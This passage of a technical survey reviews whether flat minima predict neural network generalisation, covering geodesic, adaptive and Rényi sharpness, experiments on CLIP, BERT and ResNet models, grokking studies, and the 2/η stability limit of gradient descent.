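The perturbation then follows a geodesic, which is the shortest path between nearby points under the metric. In the two-weight network, the inverse metric is ordinary distance between the logarithms of the weights. Geodesics are therefore straight lines in log u and log v, and one that starts by changing both weights at the fractional rate b reaches (ueᵇ, veᵇ) after one unit of time. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss after one unit of time along any geodesic whose initial velocity has length at most ρ.

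For ρ = 0.1, b is 0.0707. At every minimum, the product uv grows from 1 to e^0.1414 = 1.1519, and the loss rises to 0.0115. The straight step used in adaptive sharpness raises the loss to 0.0107.

For attention, no exact formula for the geodesics is known under either metric, so Da Silva and colleagues use a second-order approximation. Under the inverse metric, a path that starts with velocity P ends near

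U + P + ½P(UᵀU)⁻¹(PᵀU + UᵀP) − ½U(UᵀU)⁻¹PᵀP.

For single numbers this is u(1 + b + ½b²), the first three terms of the series for ueᵇ. Auto-PGD searches for the worst P and Q, as it did in Andriushchenko and colleagues' work on adaptive sharpness. The extra matrix multiplications take little time compared with running the network forwards and backwards.

Geodesic sharpness reduces to adaptive sharpness if the only symmetry is the rescaling of single weights, the metric is the inverse one, and we replace the curved paths with straight steps. In attention layers, using straight steps would not be enough, because the metric still combines different weights.

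The measure would also be invariant with straight paths in place of curved ones, because a straight step from U to U + P becomes a straight step from UA⁻¹ to (U + P)A⁻¹, with the same length under the metric and the same loss at the end. At a minimum of the loss, bending the path changes the rise in loss only by terms of order ρ³. The change is larger, of order ρ², away from a minimum, because the gradient is not zero there.

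The version they apply to whole transformers is only partly invariant, because it uses the new metric for attention weights and the adaptive correction for all other weights. Adding the same vector to every row of a softmax classifier, the symmetry that Opazo studied, can therefore still change the result. The inverse metric is also undefined if UᵀU has no inverse, so they add a small multiple of the identity to UᵀU, which makes the invariance approximate.

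The published method would need a further change to handle rotary position encodings. It excludes all the directions that are redundant in ordinary attention, but in a rotary model most of those for the queries and keys affect the output.

### Tests on three sets of models

Da Silva and colleagues compared geodesic and adaptive sharpness on three sets of models, using Kendall's τ between sharpness and the generalisation gap.

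| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, inverse metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

A diagonal network sums the outputs of two-weight networks, one for each input feature, so it computes a linear regression in which feature i has the coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Da Silva and colleagues generated random data with 200 features, 90% of which had a true coefficient of zero. They trained 50 networks to a training loss of 10⁻⁵ and used the test loss as the gap.

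This experiment provides little evidence about attention, because the only continuous symmetry here is rescaling, which adaptive sharpness already handles. At an exact minimum and for a small radius, adaptive sharpness and the inverse-metric version are equal. The difference between −0.68 and −0.83 must therefore come from something else, such as the remaining training error or the size of the radius.

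The mixed metric raises a bigger doubt, because it gives the strongest correlation of the three even though, at an exact fit and for small ρ, its sharpness has the same value for all 50 networks. The Fisher information had the same problem. Under the mixed metric, a path with initial velocity of length ρ changes the coefficients in a straight line, by a vector δ of length up to √2ρ. At an exact fit, this raises the loss by ‖Xδ‖², where X is the table of training inputs. For small ρ, the largest increase is therefore 2ρ²λ_max(XᵀX), which depends only on the inputs.

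The ImageNet test is better evidence. The 72 models were all fine-tuned from the same CLIP vision transformer with randomly chosen training settings, and their gaps in error rate ranged from about 4 to 20 percentage points. Da Silva and colleagues measured sharpness on 2,048 training images, averaging over batches of 256. The τ was −0.71, which means that the model that was sharper by their measure had the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs, compared with 70% for adaptive sharpness.

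The third test used BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and measured sharpness on 1,024 training examples in batches of 128. All 35 models had gaps between roughly 10.2 and 10.8 percentage points, so there was little variation to predict. If sharpness and the gap were unrelated, τ for 35 models would typically differ from zero by about 0.12. The adaptive value of 0.06 is well within that range. The values of 0.28 and 0.38 are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are still modest, since even at 0.38 the sharper model has the larger gap in 69% of pairs.

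The 0.28 is also the best of four results. Da Silva and colleagues varied the small constant they add to UᵀU and obtained 0.21 with no constant, 0.28 with 0.0001, 0.25 with 0.001 and 0.24 with 0.01.

They then switched off parts of the method on the BERT models to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Inverse metric | Mixed metric |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Straight steps, corrected length | 0.22 | 0.24 |
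| Curved steps, uncorrected length | −0.15 | 0.01 |

The correlation vanishes or changes sign without the corrected length, which fits the argument that the metric provides the invariance. The benefit of curved paths is less certain. They add 0.06 to the correlation with one metric and 0.14 with the other, differences that could easily be noise with only 35 models. Da Silva and colleagues call the higher-order terms "crucial", but their results clearly support this only for the mixed metric, and only in one set of models.

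### The changing sign

If flat minima generalise better, τ should be positive. It was positive for the BERT models but strongly negative for the other two sets, where the sharpest models had the smallest gaps. Da Silva and colleagues do not explain this. They note that the sign is the same for both metrics within each task, and that adaptive sharpness has the same sign wherever its correlation is clear. They suspect that the sign depends partly on the data.

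The formulas for diagonal networks suggest how sharper networks could generalise better. If XᵀX = I and the fit is exact, sharpness under the inverse metric is proportional to the largest βᵢ². The coefficient vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have length 1, but the first is four times as sharp. Most of the true coefficients in this experiment are zero, so a network that generalises well should have a few large coefficients and therefore be sharper. If the true coefficients were all of similar size, we would expect the opposite. Real training data don't meet these assumptions exactly, but the formula shows that removing every symmetry does not determine whether sharper networks generalise better or worse.

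No comparable explanation exists for ImageNet. The training settings, which varied randomly between the CLIP models, may have affected both sharpness and generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found only weak correlations between the two in transformers, and suspected that sharpness reflected settings such as the learning rate. A better measure of sharpness could also correlate more closely with such a setting, which would strengthen its correlation with generalisation even if sharpness had no causal effect.

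This uncertainty limits the uses of geodesic sharpness. Someone with a new task would not know whether to choose the sharper or the flatter of two models without first measuring the gap on many others. Training to reduce geodesic sharpness would also be risky. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments by late 2026. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay. With AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, ordinary sharpness also had a strong negative correlation with the gap in loss. Ordinary sharpness does not correct for the attention symmetry, so this result is not a replication, but it suggests that the unexpected sign is not limited to geodesic sharpness.

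The closest theoretical work, *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gives a reason to expect the usual relationship, in which lower sharpness goes with lower error on new data. It proves that, for squared error and an exact fit, low sharpness after removing symmetries limits how fast the network's output changes as a training input moves. If most new inputs lie close to training inputs, and the network is linear around each training input, this in turn limits the error on new data.

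The result is an upper limit, so it does not rule out sharper networks that generalise better. In its experiment, all 28 two-layer ReLU networks that fitted the data had errors well below the limit. The test was easy, with 25 training points in four dimensions and every test point within 0.15 of a training point. The paper describes its evidence as limited and says that links between flatness and generalisation are hard to reproduce in deep networks.

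## Do minima with a smaller eigenvalue generalise better?

Sometimes they do, but neither a small λ_max nor low adaptive sharpness is a reliable sign that a network will generalise well. The idea that flat minima generalise better can mean three different things:

- **Correlation:** among a set of trained networks, the flatter ones tend to do better on new data.
- **Sufficiency:** a network with very low sharpness will do well, although some sharper ones may do well too.
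- **Cause:** making a network flatter improves its performance on new data.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, if a high learning rate flattened minima and separately improved generalisation, flatness would be correlated with better generalisation without causing it.

### Early evidence for a correlation

Interest in the question revived in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues compared networks trained with small and large batches. The large-batch networks did worse on new data and had sharper minima. This correlation came from varying only the batch size, so another effect of batch size could explain it.

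Jiang and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2019 on image classifiers trained with many different settings. They compared more than 40 measures, and those based on sharpness were among the best predictors of generalisation, according to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021).

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averaging over many comparisons can hide failures. Suppose a measure has a τ of 0.8 in nine settings and −0.5 in a tenth. Its average is 0.67, which looks good even though the measure tends to rank networks backwards in the tenth setting. They argued that a measure should work in every setting, since a real explanation of generalisation would.

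The best-known evidence for adaptive sharpness comes from Kwon and colleagues. They trained a WideResNet-28-2 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). Among the networks with training accuracy above 99%, τ between sharpness and generalisation gap was 0.174 for raw sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. This means the sharper network had the larger gap in about 59% of pairs by the raw measure and 82% by the adaptive one.

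They also calculated τ for each setting separately, by varying that setting while holding the other three fixed and then averaging the results.

| Setting varied | Raw sharpness | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the weight decay setting. Averaged over the other three settings, τ is 0.44 for raw sharpness and 0.39 for adaptive sharpness, so the correction doesn't help there. We would expect this because weight decay distorts λ_max in networks with batch normalisation, as described earlier. The correction removes that distortion, but we can't conclude from these results that it has much other benefit.

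Both values of τ are also somewhat optimistic, because Kwon and colleagues tried many radii ρ for each measure and kept the one that correlated best with the generalisation gaps of these same networks.

### What a generalisation bound can show

Theory seems to offer a more direct argument. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* motivates SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that holds with high probability over the choice of training examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the version in Kwon and colleagues' paper for an ordinary ball of radius ρ is

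loss on new data ≤ max L(w + d) + √(k log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) / (n − 1)),

where the maximum is over steps d of length at most ρ, k is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. The proof assumes that adding random noise to the weights would not, on average, reduce the loss on new data.

The bound guarantees a low loss on new data if its right-hand side is small, but for networks of ordinary size the right-hand side is large. With a million weights, 50,000 examples and ρ equal to the length of the weight vector, the square root is about 3.7, which is no use as a bound on a loss that cannot exceed 1. To bring the square root below 1, ρ would have to be more than four times the length of the weight vector, and steps that large would ruin the network.

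Some other PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter, but even a tight upper limit doesn't show which of two networks has the lower error. A network with a limit of 0.3 could have a true error of 0.2, while one with a limit of 0.5 has a true error of 0.1. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the real example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many patterns a model can fit. It appears in generalisation bounds as a penalty, yet networks with a larger VC dimension typically generalise better. A bound therefore gives a reason to test whether sharpness predicts generalisation, but the test has to be experimental.

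### Lowering λ_max without improving accuracy

If a smaller λ_max caused better generalisation, methods that reduce it should help reliably. Kaur and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11 networks without batch normalisation. They trained every network to 99% training accuracy, using batches of 100 or 5,000 images.

Raising the learning rate reduced λ_max at batch sizes of both 100 and 5,000. At 100, test accuracy rose as λ_max fell, as the flat-minima hypothesis predicts. At 5,000, accuracy stopped improving beyond some point, even though λ_max kept falling and stayed close to 2/η. At intermediate batch sizes, the benefit of a high learning rate faded gradually as the batches grew.

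The small-batch networks were flatter overall, but some had values of λ_max similar to those of large-batch networks and were still much more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that λ_max only matters once it is low enough.

SAM gave the same pattern. A larger SAM radius reduced λ_max at both batch sizes, but accuracy improved only with small batches and stayed the same or fell slightly with large ones. A ResNet-32 without batch normalisation behaved similarly. SAM did improve accuracy at both batch sizes when VGG-11 had batch normalisation, but Kaur and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed.

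Three further experiments separated λ_max from accuracy in other ways:

- **Batch size and learning rate together.** Kaur and colleagues trained VGG-11 with batches of 100, 200 and 500 and learning rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, so the ratio of the two stayed the same. Test accuracy was about the same in all three cases, but λ_max was lower at higher learning rates.
- **Dropout.** In a small fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, more dropout generally reduced λ_max. Accuracy improved up to a dropout rate of about 0.2 and then declined. At a batch size of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, a dropout rate of 0.7 gave a smaller λ_max than a rate of 0.1, but worse accuracy.
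- **Batch normalisation.** Adding it to VGG-11 changed λ_max very little at most learning rates. It made accuracy worse at low learning rates and better at high ones.

These results are strong evidence that a small λ_max is not enough for good generalisation, because the networks with the smallest λ_max were often not the best. A smaller λ_max is also unlikely to explain why high learning rates and SAM help, since both can reduce λ_max without improving generalisation. The results do not rule out a correlation in a narrower setting, such as small-batch training of one architecture, where Kaur and colleagues found one. They studied only raw λ_max, so a corrected measure might still do better.

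### Adaptive sharpness in larger models

Andriushchenko and colleagues studied this question in 2023 with much larger models than earlier studies had used. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, and measured sharpness on the same training images or texts for every model in a group. They used test error instead of the generalisation gap, and reported that the gap gave similar trends.

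They began with three sets of transformers that other researchers had trained:

- 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- The 72 CLIP models described in the previous section.
- 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on MNLI, which differed only in their random seed.

They also examined vision transformers first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Finally, they trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. This last experiment tested whether the earlier results came from using transformers, from using large datasets, or from stopping training too far from a minimum.

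The table gives τ between adaptive sharpness and test error. A positive value means flatter models tended to have lower test error. "Normalised" means the logits were normalised before sharpness was measured, to remove the effect of output scale.

| Models | Worst-case, normalised | Worst-case, ordinary | Average, normalised | Average, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
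| ImageNet, after 21,000 classes | −0.48 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.35 | −0.34 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.36 |
| Transformers on CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 | −0.11 | −0.45 |

These values are for one radius per measure and model set, and other radii gave different values. No column is positive throughout. For the 56 ImageNet models, average sharpness has a τ of 0.44 with normalised logits and −0.44 without. If sharpness and error were unrelated, τ for 56 models would typically differ from zero by only about 0.09, so neither value is likely to be chance. In these models, lower sharpness tends to go with lower error when the logits are normalised and with higher error when they are not.

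The value of 0.44 is not enough to show that average sharpness with normalised logits is the right measure, because the same measure gives −0.12 for the transformers pretrained on 21,000 classes and −0.35 for BERT.

Correcting for scale does not consistently help either. For the 200 ResNets, worst-case sharpness within an ordinary ball had a τ between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the radius. Adaptive sharpness had a τ between −0.42 and −0.17 without normalised logits, and between −0.52 and 0.19 with them. Kwon and colleagues had found the reverse on the same dataset.

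Da Silva and colleagues later found a τ of −0.41 for the same CLIP models, which is further from zero than the values here. They compared adaptive sharpness with the generalisation gap, which can rank models differently from test error when some models fit their training data better than others.

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that their results support neither correlation, which they call the strong hypothesis, nor sufficiency, which they call the weak one.

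### Correlations within subgroups

The CIFAR-10 experiment also suggests why earlier studies found a correlation. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup (a method that blends pairs of training images), flatter networks had clearly lower test error. The correlation broke down only when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared all the groups together.

Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 8%, 9% and 10%, while three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. Within each group, τ is 1. Across all six networks, the sharper network has the higher error in 6 pairs and the lower error in 9, so τ is −0.2. Augmentation increased sharpness and reduced test error, which hides the trend within each group.

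The small vision transformers did not show a strong positive correlation even within groups. Some had the same test error although their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

The correlation within groups may come from the learning rate. For both architectures, networks trained with higher learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially within groups. For ResNets trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation too, so sharpness and test error fall together.

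Studies that vary other settings may be detecting the same effect. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that a high learning rate helps mainly by increasing the noise in SGD, and that batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect it. Kwon and colleagues varied three of these four settings, but not augmentation or mixup. Their τ of 0.636 may therefore mostly show that adaptive sharpness tracks training noise.

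### The opposite sign on shifted data

If the learning-rate explanation is right, flatter models should do worse where a high learning rate is harmful. Fine-tuning CLIP is one such case, so it can test the explanation. CLIP learned its features from a much larger dataset than ImageNet, and a low learning rate preserves more of them, which helps on images that differ from the ImageNet photographs.

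The results fit this prediction. With worst-case adaptive sharpness and ordinary logits, τ was 0.20 on the standard ImageNet test images. It was −0.18 on sketches, −0.51 on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and −0.58 on ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them). A τ of −0.58 means that the sharper model had the lower error in 79% of pairs. Models with high errors on these images tended to have been fine-tuned with high learning rates.

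The flatter models did worse on the shifted images, which is a problem for one of the usual arguments for flat minima. The argument is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and that this shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum. If that were the main effect, flatness should have helped most on the shifted images.

The results for the BERT models did not support the argument either. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. On one part of HANS, errors ranged from 45% to 95%, so there were large differences to predict. τ was between −0.24 and −0.09 for worst-case sharpness and reached −0.58 for average sharpness, so here too flatter models tended to do worse.

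### A model in which the right measure depends on the data

Diagonal linear networks are simple enough to show exactly what each kind of sharpness measures. As in the previous section, the network predicts Σ xᵢuᵢvᵢ, so it is a linear regression with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Suppose that it fits the training data exactly, that the table of inputs X satisfies XᵀX = I, and that the loss is half the sum of squared errors. The Hessian then splits into one block for each coefficient, with rows

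(vᵢ², uᵢvᵢ)
(uᵢvᵢ, uᵢ²).

The eigenvalues of a block are 0 and uᵢ² + vᵢ². The trace of the full Hessian is therefore the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ² over all coefficients, and λ_max is the largest value of uᵢ² + vᵢ². Both change if we multiply every uᵢ by α and divide every vᵢ by α, although the coefficients stay the same.

Andriushchenko and colleagues remove this dependence with a special scaling. The step in uᵢ is multiplied by √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and the step in vᵢ by √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). (The paper prints these two factors the other way round, which must be a slip, because the result would then still depend on α.) The corrected block has rows

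(|βᵢ|, βᵢ)
(βᵢ, |βᵢ|),

with eigenvalues 0 and 2|βᵢ|. Half the corrected trace, which determines the average rise in loss, is now the sum of |βᵢ|, known as the 1-norm. Half the corrected λ_max, which determines the worst-case rise, is the largest |βᵢ|.

The standard element-wise correction, which scales each step by the size of the weight, is also unaffected by α but gives different values. Half the trace becomes the sum of βᵢ², and half of λ_max becomes the largest βᵢ². The table compares two networks using all these measures.

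| Measure | β = (1, 0, 0, 0) | β = (½, ½, ½, ½) | Flatter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, special scaling | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Worst-case, special scaling | 1 | ½ | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| Average, element-wise scaling | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Worst-case, element-wise scaling | 1 | ¼ | (½, ½, ½, ½) |

Which ranking is useful depends on the data. A small 1-norm is a good sign if most of the true coefficients are zero, and a small largest coefficient is a better sign if they are all of similar size. We cannot determine which case holds from the loss surface around a minimum.

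To check this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal networks on data in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. As the theory predicts, the corrected trace tracked the 1-norm closely, and its τ with test loss was about 0.8, higher than the raw trace's. The corrected λ_max could rank the networks in the opposite order to the corrected trace. So even in this simple model, no single measure of sharpness works for all data. For a vision transformer trained on photographs, nobody knows which measure would work best.

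### Are the flattest solutions safe?

Even if flatness correlates poorly with generalisation overall, the very flattest networks might still be good. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that this depends on the architecture. They study two-layer ReLU networks, measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, and use a task in which each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the right output is the product of the first two. They find three different outcomes:

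- If the hidden units have no biases and there is enough training data, every flattest network that fits the data also generalises.
- If the hidden units have biases, some of the flattest networks do not generalise, and training methods that reduce sharpness can end up at bad solutions.
- With a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden values of each example separately, some of the flattest networks do not generalise, but training methods that reduce sharpness still find good ones.

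We can construct a bad network of the second kind by giving each training input xᵢ its own hidden unit,

ReLU(c(xᵢ·x − d + 1)).

If x equals xᵢ, the dot product is d and the unit outputs c. For any other input, the dot product is at most d − 2, so the unit outputs 0. An outgoing weight of yᵢ/c then gives the right output yᵢ. This network has memorised its n training examples and outputs 0 for every new input.

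No other network of this type that fits the data is flatter. When the loss is half the squared error and the fit is exact, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. A unit that outputs r > 0 and has outgoing weight a contributes r² + a²(d + 1) to this squared length, and this contribution is at least 2|a|r√(d + 1). On each example, the values of |a|r add up to at least 1, because the network's output is 1 or −1. The trace is therefore at least 2√(d + 1). The Hessian has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so λ_max is at least 2√(d + 1)/n.

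The memorising network reaches both limits when c is the fourth root of d + 1. Each example uses its own unit, so the n gradients are at right angles and the n nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. With 30 inputs and 100 examples, λ_max is 0.11. This is the smallest value possible for an exact fit, but it does not guarantee good generalisation, since the network is useless on new data.

The construction needs biases. Without them, a hidden unit that is off for an input x is usually on for −x. The unit is therefore active for about half of all inputs and cannot respond to a single example without affecting many others.

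The third outcome is the most informative about why SAM-like methods work. If some of the flattest networks generalise badly but these methods still find ones that generalise well, low sharpness cannot be the whole reason. The path that training takes must also matter.

### Rényi sharpness

Some recent work looks for a better measure instead of giving up on curvature. *Rényi Sharpness* proposes that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. It divides each eigenvalue λᵢ of one layer's Hessian by the trace, which gives positive numbers pᵢ that add up to 1, and defines Rényi sharpness as

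−(1/(1 − α)) log(Σ pᵢ^α),

where α is a positive number other than 1 that the user chooses. This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread.

For the eigenvalues (10, 0, 0), Rényi sharpness is 0, its highest value. For (6, 6, 6), it is −log 3, or about −1.10, the lowest value for three eigenvalues. A smaller α gives more weight to small eigenvalues, so the Rényi sharpness of (10, 1, 1) is −0.80 with α = 0.5 and −0.42 with α = 1.5.

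Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all the eigenvalues of its Hessian by the same number, so Rényi sharpness does not change. But it is not sharpness in the usual sense, because minima with eigenvalues (6, 6, 6) and (600, 600, 600) get the same score, although the loss rises a hundred times as fast around the second. In the two-weight network each layer has a single weight, so the measure is 0 at every minimum.

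The paper tests the measure on ResNets and a vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It reports that the measure correlates more strongly with the gap in loss than the trace, SAM's sharpness, adaptive sharpness and several other measures do. This result is promising, but the test favours the new measure. The plots use the α that gave the highest correlation for each layer, and each network has many layers. SAM's sharpness and adaptive sharpness also had their radius tuned, but the trace has nothing to tune.

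The paper partly answers this concern with a rule for choosing α from the shape of the eigenvalue distribution. The rule agreed with the best α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases (89%). A stronger test would fix α and the layer in advance and then measure the correlation on new networks. The networks differed only in learning rate, optimiser and weight decay, so it is unclear whether Rényi sharpness would still correlate with generalisation if augmentation and mixup also varied, as they did when adaptive sharpness failed.

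A training method based on Rényi sharpness gave slightly higher accuracy than SAM, for example 97.13% against 96.95% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. This is little evidence about Rényi sharpness itself, because the method replaces the Hessian with squared gradient entries to save computation. In practice, the method moves the weights along the gradient, as SAM does, but by a different distance, and downhill if α is below 1.

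### Regularisation that makes minima sharper

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness mainly reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. Its experiments compare networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, three common aids to generalisation. For each of ten random seeds, all versions started from the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so differences between them come from the aids. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where a larger relative flatness means a sharper minimum.

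| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aids | 72.0 | 28.1 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 27.9 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 20.6 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 10.4 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 6.9 | 4,971 |

The best network was the sharpest and the worst was the flattest. Even SAM, which is designed to find flat minima, made this network sharper by this measure. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. There were exceptions on TinyImageNet, where SAM without augmentation improved accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly reduced both sharpness measures reported there, the Fisher–Rao norm and the average change in loss under small changes to the weights.

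Part of the pattern may come from the scale of the outputs. Adding the generalisation gap to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 100% for the network without aids and about 98% for the one with augmentation and SAM. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as a classifier becomes more confident, and none of the paper's measures corrects for this. The network without aids may therefore be flat largely because it is very confident about images it has memorised. In that case, low sharpness would still be a poor guide to quality, but the pattern would not show that good networks are sharp because their functions are complicated.

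A simpler experiment in the paper avoids the question of memorisation. A small network had to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. As the circles moved closer together, the trained networks became sharper, although all of them classified every test point correctly. The boundary had less room between the circles, so small changes to the weights did more damage. The experiment shows that we cannot judge a sharpness value without knowing the task. It does not show whether the flatter of two solutions to the same task generalises better, because the networks it compares learned different tasks.

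The paper also found that, among networks trained without any aids, flatter ones had clearly smaller generalisation gaps. Networks trained with both augmentation and SAM showed no such trend. This resembles Andriushchenko and colleagues' finding that, for ResNets, the correlation held only among similarly trained networks.

### Is flatness necessary? The evidence from grokking

The most direct way to test whether sharpness affects generalisation is to change sharpness deliberately and measure how well the network generalises. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* by studying grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and starts to generalise only much later. The delay lets researchers see which properties of the network change when generalisation begins.

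In one experiment, a two-layer transformer was trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Relative flatness, a measure on which higher values mean greater sharpness, stayed high while the network was memorising and fell steeply at about the time it began to generalise. This timing is consistent with flatness causing generalisation, but also with generalisation causing flatness or something else causing both.

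So they also trained networks with a loss that rewards sharpness by subtracting a multiple of an upper bound on relative flatness. A ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best. A vision transformer trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes reached 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy recovered, and the ResNet's sharpness measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end.

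Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, but their results have other explanations. They acknowledge that the reward conflicts with the ordinary loss, because it is effective only when the network's predictions are uncertain, while cross-entropy favours confident ones. The reward may therefore have harmed accuracy by disrupting training in general. They also applied standard regularisation methods after removing the reward, which could account for some of the recovery.

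The ResNet-18 results in the table above also suggest that flatness is not necessary for good generalisation. Networks with a relative flatness of 2,903 and 4,971 reached about 90% accuracy, although they were sharper by this measure than the ResNet that Han and colleagues had held at about 60%. The comparison is rough, because relative flatness depends on the scale of a network's features, which may differ between the two studies.

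Opazo found a more specific problem with the upper bound that Han and colleagues used. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer can raise this bound without changing any predictions, so training that rewards a high bound can raise it partly through this shift. In Opazo's tests, the shift began to grow out of control by the fourth pass through the data when nothing held it back. Opazo also compared five pairs of otherwise identical networks, keeping the bound about 100 times higher in one network of each pair. Both networks in every pair began to generalise at the same step.

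Opazo then repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-10. Rewarding sharpness reduced accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the reward ended and the optimiser settings changed as planned. However, the runs did not consistently show the delay seen in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalises. Three runs fitted the training data but fell less than ten points behind on test accuracy, while two fell at least ten points behind without fitting the training data. In the versions that used a repaired bound, only one or two runs out of five both fitted the training data and fell at least ten points behind.

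Opazo concludes that we don't yet know whether relative flatness is necessary. Even if it is, making networks flatter than ordinary training does might bring little benefit. Han and colleagues note that rewarding sharpness does harm, but encouraging flatness does not substantially improve generalisation. They suggest that SGD already favours flat minima, and that relative flatness may be more useful for diagnosing a network than as a training target.

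## Why does the uncorrected eigenvalue still matter during training?

The uncorrected λ_max is a poor guide to generalisation, but it determines which minima gradient descent can settle at. With step size η, gradient descent is unstable at any minimum where λ_max is above 2/η, and many networks train with λ_max close to that limit. Other optimisers have similar limits, but on different measures of sharpness.

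### The limit 2/η

The one-weight loss ½ax², with positive curvature a, has slope ax. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes x to x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x. If a is below 2/η, the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, and x converges to the minimum at zero. If a is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so each step jumps across the minimum and lands further away on the other side.

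With several weights, a quadratic loss splits into one such problem for each eigenvector of the Hessian, so one eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to cause divergence. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and gradient descent converges. With η = 0.11, they are −1.2 and 0.89, so it diverges along the steep direction while converging along the other.

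For the two-weight network and η = 0.1, the limit is 20.

| Minimum | λ_max | Factor 1 − ηλ_max | Can descent settle there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.80 | Yes |
| (3, ⅓) | 9.11 | 0.09 | Yes |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | −9.0 | No |

Suppose we start at (10, 0.101), where the output for input 1 is 1.01 instead of 1. Over the next few steps, the error goes from 0.01 to −0.09, 0.81, −7.3 and 62, and the weights then grow without limit. The networks at all three minima compute the same function, but gradient descent with this step size can settle at only two of them.

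### Why the measure should depend on the parameterisation

Adaptive sharpness is 2 at all three minima, so we cannot use it to determine which of them are stable. Stability depends on how the optimiser moves the weights, and gradient descent moves them differently when we rescale them or change variables.

Suppose we store every weight w as q = w/2. The gradient with respect to q is twice as large, and each change in q changes w by twice as much, so a step with the same η moves w four times as far. Changing variables also multiplies every Hessian eigenvalue by four. At (1, 1), λ_max rises from 2 to 8 and the largest stable step size falls from 1 to 0.25. A measure unaffected by the change of variables would not reflect this drop in the largest stable step size.

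The limit also means the learning rate restricts how sharp the final minimum can be, which is one reason the learning rate can confound studies of sharpness and generalisation.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

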